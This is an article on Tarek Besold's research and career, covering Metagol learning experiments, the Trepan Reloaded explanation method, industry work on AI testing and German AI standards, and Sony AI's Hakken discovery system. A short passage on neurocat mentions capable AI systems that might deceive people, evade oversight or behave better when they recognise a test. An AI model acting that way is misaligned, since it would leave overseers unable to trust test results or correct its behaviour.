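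The second experiment, in December 2016, tested Michie's standard directly. The team disguised the grandparent problem as invented chemistry, with "exothermic" as the concept to learn, and gave it to 43 Osnabrück students with training in logic and Prolog. Twenty-two of them first studied examples and tried to find the rules. Only one succeeded, and the team left that student out of the score comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test questions. After seeing four rules learned by the program Metagol, they averaged 5.24 on a second set of questions.

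Practice could explain part of that rise, but a second group of 21 students, who did an unrelated task before seeing the rules, averaged 4.33 on their first attempt. The difference between the two groups' scores after seeing the rules was not statistically significant.

The team called this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It meets Michie's standard, but only for one small concept and for students who could already read logic programs. Any correct set of rules would presumably have helped as much, whoever wrote it. The test also required students only to apply the rules, which they could do without knowing why the rules were true. The more interesting result is that people may easily use a concept they could hardly have found for themselves. The team noted that the benefit depends on whether the machine learns the right rules, and was already running another experiment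 with people who had no background in logic or programming.

### Trepan Reloaded

Metagol's output was already readable. Besold worked with Roberto Confalonieri, Tillman Weyde and Fermín Moscoso del Prado Martín on the harder problem of explaining a trained neural network. They extended Trepan, a program from the 1990s that imitates a network with a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether an applicant is married, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Their version, which they introduced in *Trepan Reloaded* (2020), also uses an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a subject and how they relate. *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account.

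The program builds a tree as follows:

1. It asks the network to classify the training examples, so that the tree will imitate the network's answers, including its mistakes.
2. It picks the branch where a further question promises the most improvement.
3. It generates new examples that would reach that branch and asks the network to classify them too. An ordinary tree-builder has less and less data as the branches divide, but Trepan can always ask for more.
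4. It scores the possible questions and adds the best one to the tree.
5. It ends a branch when nearly all its examples belong to one class. It stops altogether when no branch needs dividing or the tree reaches a size limit.

The ontology changes the scoring in step 4. Trepan normally uses information gain, which measures how well a question separates the classes. The entropy of a set of examples S is H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each class. With two classes, entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 if all the examples belong to one class. The information gain IG is the entropy of S minus the average entropy of the groups the question splits it into, weighted by group size.

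Trepan Reloaded lowers the information gain (IG) of features linked to specific concepts. If a feature's concept covers n of the N concepts in the ontology, including itself, its information content is IC = 1 − log n / log N, and the feature's new score is (1 − IC) × IG. In a small example with N = 13, "entity" covers 12 concepts and has an information content near 0, while "loan applicant" covers 2 and has 0.73. A question about "loan applicant" therefore keeps only 27% of its gain. If its original gain was 0.30, its score falls to about 0.08, which is lower than the score of a very general question with an original gain of 0.10.

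Besold and his colleagues assumed that general concepts are more familiar and so easier to understand. They cited a 1976 study by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues in support, but that study is best known for finding that people favour a middle level of generality, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". The assumption therefore needed to be tested with people.

Besold and his co-authors trained one network on loan applications and another on heart disease records. They extracted six trees from each, in three sizes, with and without the ontology. In an online study, 63 volunteers used the trees from one of the two subjects. They classified cases, judged statements about what affected a decision, and looked for actions that would change the outcome.

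| Task | Correct with Trepan | Correct with Trepan Reloaded | Average time with Trepan | Average time with Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find an action that changes the outcome | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

Participants also rated the ontology-based trees as easier to understand. These trees were slightly simpler, but in the first two tasks their advantage remained after controlling for complexity. The last task, which comes closest to Besold and Uckelman's idea that an explanation should help people act, was also the hardest. Even with the ontology-based trees, a third of the answers were wrong, and in the detailed analysis, accuracy improved only for loans.

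The clearer trees matched the networks' answers almost as often as the original Trepan's trees did. Agreement fell from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease and from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans. The clearer heart disease tree still gave a different answer from the network in about one case in eight. Learning a tree directly from the data would avoid this mismatch, but the trees learned this way in the study were about twice as complex as the original Trepan's and no more accurate.

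The 63 volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the authors. Twenty-eight had doctorates and 47 already knew something about decision trees, so the results may not hold for ordinary bank customers or patients.

A larger problem is that the program gives a score of zero to any feature missing from the ontology. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the new trees could not mention either, however much the network relied on them. One of these trees tested gender first. Such a tree could help expose bias, as the paper notes, but it could also mislead people about what mattered most to the network. The study also cannot separate the benefit of using general concepts from that of leaving out certain features.

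In *Improving learned decision trees*, Llugiqi (2022) later tried several ways of using ontologies on seven medical datasets. These methods moderately improved accuracy in most cases, especially for trees extracted with Trepan. This is encouraging because Trepan Reloaded had lost some accuracy on both datasets it was tested on.

### Explanation research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still define explainable AI in many ways, as the definitions collected in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) show. Confalonieri has since observed that most methods describe how a system reaches a decision but leave much of the "why" unanswered. Researchers at the leading AI companies have turned to the inner workings of much larger networks. Google DeepMind's team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering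 to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, made partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved one of the current tools, which reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Besold and Uckelman had dismissed claimed matches between such layers and human concepts as "either accidental or misleading", a judgement that now looks too strong. But a list of concepts is still far from the full set of readable rules that the neural-symbolic cycle was meant to produce. Lindsey writes that it is increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

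## Industry work in health, AI testing, standards and scientific discovery

Besold's research on explanation continued in industry. In early 2019, he and two of his three co-authors on Trepan Reloaded, Confalonieri and Moscoso del Prado Martín, worked at Alpha Health in Barcelona. Besold later worked on testing AI systems and then joined Sony AI, where his team tries to predict scientific findings before anyone has published them.

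### Alpha Health

Alpha was Telefónica's "moonshot factory", a unit for risky projects that tackled very large problems. Its health project, Alpha Health, aimed to reduce chronic disease by changing people's habits. According to the slides in Alpha Health's *Artificial Intelligence in Alpha's Health Moonshot* (2019), chronic illness made up 70% of disease worldwide, and everyday behaviour drove three quarters of that. The company planned a personal health assistant that would help people eat better, exercise more, and smoke and drink less.

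Besold was the AI lead and later the chief science officer. The AI lab had about nine people and three research themes. "Empathic AI" meant recognising and responding to a user's emotions. Privacy-preserving AI meant learning from personal data without the company having to see it. Trustworthy AI meant building systems that could explain their outputs, because people would use them for sensitive decisions.

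The company's tools drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. It was working with Massachusetts General Hospital to develop a tool for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. The slides mark this tool as approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Other tools dealt with sleep, exercise, social contact, nutrition and addiction.

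Trepan Reloaded is the clearest public output from this period that carries Besold's name. Alpha Health said its techniques included decision trees, methods for explaining networks, and its own software for explainable AI. City, Besold's previous employer, was one of the company's research partners. But Trepan Reloaded used loan and heart disease records, so it does not show whether Alpha Health's users ever received such explanations.

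### AI testing at neurocat and DEKRA

Besold was chief technology officer at neurocat, which sold tools and services for testing AI systems and improving their quality. On his website, he lists his responsibilities there as technology and research, standardisation and certification, and operations and staffing. According to 1E9, he also sat on Microsoft Germany's AI expert council while he held the job.

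His Sony AI staff page describes neurocat as an "AI safety startup". Here, "safety" means that a system works reliably under the conditions in which it will be used. For example, if a car uses a neural network to recognise stop signs, a tester can add fog, glare or a few stickers to the pictures and measure how often the network misses the sign. The manufacturer can then improve the network or restrict where the car may use it.

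The same term also covers research on controlling highly capable AI systems that can plan and act for themselves. Researchers in this area study whether such systems might pursue goals their developers did not intend, deceive people or evade oversight. Both kinds of work involve testing, but a highly capable system, unlike a stop-sign detector, might recognise a test and behave better during it, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave later. Nothing in the public descriptions of neurocat suggests that it worked on this problem.

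Besold also co-wrote a 2023 survey of 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry, on how often attackers target such systems. The subject is close to neurocat's business, but the staff page does not connect the survey to any of his employers.

Besold next became head of strategic AI at DEKRA DIGITAL, the digital innovation unit of DEKRA. DEKRA began in 1925 with vehicle testing for road safety, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in automotive AI will determine the future of mobility*. This is the least documented of his industry jobs, and his biographies give his job title but name no report, product or test method from his time there.

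### The German committee on AI standards

According to MWC Barcelona, Besold was the founding chairman of the German committee that works on AI standards from 2018 to 2023. Testing companies need such standards as agreed requirements to test against. The committee now belongs jointly to DIN and DKE, the German commission for electrical and information technology standards.

It is mainly a "mirror committee", which follows the work of international and European committees and prepares Germany's contribution. It mirrors the AI subcommittee run by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Artificial intelligence*. It also mirrors JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21's standards are meant primarily to support EU law and policy, according to DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence*.

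If the international subcommittee circulated a draft on how to measure robustness, a German carmaker might think the proposed test too expensive, while a consumer group might think it too easy to pass. The mirror committee has to turn such comments into a single German position and submit it. Its tasks also included proposing new subjects for standards at every level (DIN, 2019). As chairman, Besold helped the committee reach agreement, but the resulting texts are collective work.

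He was also involved in DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which the German economics ministry commissioned. It lists him, affiliated with neurocat, among the members and permanent guests of the steering group. Wolfgang Wahlster, a leading German AI researcher, chaired the group, which met six times in 2020 and adopted the final recommendations by consensus. Seven working groups with about 300 experts did the detailed work. Maximilian Poretschkin of the Fraunhofer research organisation and Daniel Loevenich of Germany's information security office led the working group on testing and certification.

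The roadmap identified more than 70 needs for standards and made five main recommendations. The recommendations covered shared data models, a basic security standard, a quick check of how much harm a system could do, a national testing programme called "Trusted AI", and the use of practical cases to find where standards were missing.

DIN and DKE gave "Trusted AI" the highest priority and wanted it to start as soon as possible. They argued that Germany lacked reliable test methods for AI, without which nobody could support a claim that a system was trustworthy. The programme would develop repeatable tests of reliability, robustness, performance and functional safety, try them out on real applications, and turn the results into standards. The tests would examine both the AI product and how the company developing or supplying it managed its work, so that certification could rest on both.

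The roadmap's example of machine translation shows how requirements might rise with the possible harm:

| Use of the translation | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Private emails and chats | No special measures |
| Public news sites | Disclosure to regulators and checks afterwards |
| Technical operating manuals | Approval before use |
| Contracts and medical letters | Continuous supervision |
| Testimony in court | Prohibition |

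For the three middle levels, the proposal also set rising minimum scores on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The requirement is easy to test, but BLEU mostly counts matching words and phrases, so a translated medical letter could score well even if it left out the word "not". Certification would therefore need other tests, which is partly why the roadmap called for more research on quality measures.

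After the first edition of the roadmap, DIN set up a working group on AI quality and test methods, and a second edition followed in 2022. By May 2023, the joint committee had a temporary group working on a matrix for classifying how critical an AI system is, according to DIN (2023). Other projects in DIN's list cover explainability, uncertainty in machine learning and requirements for the tools that test AI. These projects show that the roadmap influenced the standards agenda, but not whether the resulting tests work.

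European standards have become more important since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, because companies can use harmonised standards to show that they meet the Act's requirements. In September 2024, *Vorstellung der Ad-Hoc-Gruppe KI-Prüfung* (Heß, 2024) gave the end of 2025 as the target for JTC 21 to develop these standards. In its committee report for 2025, DIN described very uneven progress on four EU standardisation requests, one of them for AI. This does not show how many of the AI standards met the target or were ready by late 2026.

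### Scientific Discovery at Sony AI

Sony AI opened its Barcelona office, its fourth location, in June 2024. In the announcement, Sony AI (2024) named Besold as the leader of Scientific Discovery, then its newest flagship project, which develops tools to help scientists form hypotheses. The office was also meant to host research on food, flavour and smell.

The underlying research was older and, according to Sony AI's *Behind the Research* (2024), began with an idea from the executive Michael Spranger and the Systems Biology Institute in Tokyo. Scientists published about 500,000 articles in 1980 and more than 2.5 million in 2020, too many for anyone to follow. Sony AI researcher Uchenna Akujuobi and others built a model called THiGER to look for connections implied but not yet stated in this literature.

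THiGER works on a knowledge graph, a network of concepts, such as foods and diseases, linked by the relations between them. The researchers divide the graph into a series of snapshots so the model can learn how links appear over time and predict which unconnected concepts will be linked next. In one case study, the model connected flaxseed oil with gum inflammation and tooth-root decay. The oil's antibacterial properties made the connection plausible, but Sony AI did not report a trial with patients.

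In 2025 the team presented a version that concentrates on the most informative training examples, along with the Gastro-Health Project, which Besold co-authored. According to Sony AI's *Scientific Discovery* (2025), Gastro-Health combines a person's diet, medicines, health data and mood to give advice about food. For example, it can warn someone taking a statin, a cholesterol-lowering medicine, about grapefruit juice. In support of the system, Sony AI compared platforms on five features chosen by the team, and only Gastro-Health offered all five. The comparison shows what the system is supposed to do, but it doesn't measure whether the advice improves anyone's health.

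*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, September 2026), the main result so far, presents a system that predicts both whether two concepts are related and how. For example, it might predict that a drug prevents a disease, not merely that the two are connected. Its biomedical graph contains about 7.1 million facts about 254,806 concepts, which remained after the team cleaned an initial set of 249 million facts.

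Hakken scores each pair of concepts in two ways and combines the results. One score is based on how the graph around the pair changes over time. The other comes from Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose language model, which is given 20 sentences about each concept that don't mention the other concept. Hakken adjusts the combined scores so that about 70% of predictions with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct.

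In the main test, the team trained the models on relations known by 2020 and checked their predictions against later publications.

| Model | Recall, all relation types equal | F1, all relation types equal | F1, common types count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| tNodeEmbed, an earlier graph model | 27.4% | 29.2% | 63.5% |
| THiGER | 46.1% | 51.0% | 78.0% |
| Hakken's model | 60.7% | 51.2% | 73.7% |

Recall is the share of later relations that the model predicted. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of its predictions that later appeared. Adding the language model helped Hakken find many more of the rarer relations, but more of its predictions remained unconfirmed, so the overall gain was small. Besold and colleagues give recall more weight because an unconfirmed prediction may be a discovery nobody has made yet. That is reasonable, but it also makes it hard to tell wrong predictions from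 correct ones that have yet to be confirmed.

The team also trained the system on what scientists knew in 1990, 2000 and 2010, and tested it on the following decade. Average recall across relation types fell by only 8% from the first years to the last, and stayed well above a baseline with randomly assigned scores. But the version of Mistral 7B that the team used came out in May 2024, and its training data probably included text about many of the discoveries it was supposed to predict. The team supplied only sentences from the earlier period and thought leakage from the model's original training was very unlikely, but could not rule it out. The historical results are therefore less convincing than predictions of findings that nobody had published.

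### Explanations and laboratory tests

Hakken explains a prediction with short chains of known facts. Suppose it predicts that a drug treats a disease, and the graph already records that the drug blocks a protein and that the protein worsens the disease. The explanation program calculates how high the prediction would score with only these two facts, and how far the score would fall without them. The prediction depends on this chain if removing it lowers the score, say from 0.8 to 0.5, and on something else if the score doesn't change.

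This tests relevance better than the separate reasoning program Besold proposed with Doran in 2017, because it examines how particular facts affect the score. Retraining Hakken for every chain would take too much computation, so the program uses a smaller network that imitates Hakken's scores. As with Trepan, an explanation can be wrong where the smaller network's scores differ from Hakken's.

For the laboratory tests, Besold and colleagues started with 1,543,297 hypotheses about genes and other concepts related to ageing. Software reduced the list, and biologists picked three hypotheses that they found interesting. An independent laboratory then tested them:

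- **TP53 affects the expression of BAMBI.** TP53 is the most commonly mutated gene in human cancer. Increasing its protein also increased BAMBI's expression, which confirmed the link.
- **RAF1 decreases the expression of TNF.** RAF1 is an enzyme involved in cell growth, and TNF promotes inflammation. TNF expression rose after the laboratory treated cells with a RAF1 inhibitor, and the team counted the link as confirmed.
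- **SOAT1 affects the activity of STAT3.** Stimulating SOAT1, which helps cells store cholesterol, had no visible effect on STAT3.

The RAF1 result supports a link between RAF1 and TNF but leaves its direction uncertain. If the inhibitor suppressed RAF1, the rise in TNF fits Hakken's prediction. But the team also saw signs that the inhibitor had activated RAF1, as such drugs can. In that case, TNF rose with RAF1 activity, the opposite of what Hakken had predicted.

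Two new links are a real result, but two successes out of three are not enough to estimate the success rate of the other 1.5 million hypotheses. The biologists chose from a filtered list, and TP53 is known to affect many genes, so a prediction that it affects another had a fair chance of being right. Testing a larger random sample, alongside pairs that experts chose without Hakken, would show how much the system adds.

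Researchers at seven organisations also tried a version of Hakken, and the team described their feedback as "overwhelmingly positive", especially about the explanations. Biologists had found some earlier models too complex and preferred simpler chains of evidence, according to Sony AI (2026). This fits Besold and Uckelman's earlier requirement that an explanation suit the person who asked for it. Hakken still cannot represent quantities or conditions, such as the dose at which a drug works, and it does not predict when a discovery will happen.

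### Public views on AI

In a June 2024 interview with Sony AI, Besold said he wanted AI to take over repetitive work and offer creative professionals more options, while leaving them the decisions about shapes, wording and stories. For scientists, he wanted it to summarise research and suggest hypotheses. He said developers should consider how automation affects creative professions and build technology that "does not supplant" the people in them. With Hakken, biologists have so far chosen what to test, which fits this division of work. But its developers also want it to design experiments, which would shift more of the scientist's work to the machine.

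He also thought public debate about AI had become more balanced, moving from no discussion, to only positive news, to an increasingly careful discussion of advantages and disadvantages.

Besold has made no known public statement on catastrophic risks from AI or on how governments should regulate it. His biographies describe him as a consulting AI policy expert, and he has advised CalvinRisk, a start-up that helps companies manage AI risks, but neither role reveals his position. A steering group agreed on the roadmap's recommendations, so they don't establish his personal views either.

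Besold told Sony AI that large datasets had driven recent progress, but that specialised systems often had little suitable data and little room for error. He said developers would therefore have to add knowledge from experts such as chemists or physicians, which would favour neurosymbolic systems.

Events in 2026 count against a strong version of this claim. General models made major advances that year in research mathematics, a specialised field with no room for error, as OpenAI (October 2026) described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Some of the models' proofs exist in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Lean is a symbolic system, so neural and symbolic methods worked together, but the symbolic part checked proofs rather than making up for scarce data.

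Biology may suit his view better, because it has no equivalent of Lean and laboratory tests can be slow and ambiguous. Hakken's use of curated facts gives his view some support, but the main comparison did not include a large general model, so it cannot show which approach works better. Besold and colleagues now favour combining the two approaches. They suggest giving Hakken's predictions to systems such as Google's AI Co-Scientist, which uses general language models to propose hypotheses, and using Hakken's confidence scores to check the models' output.
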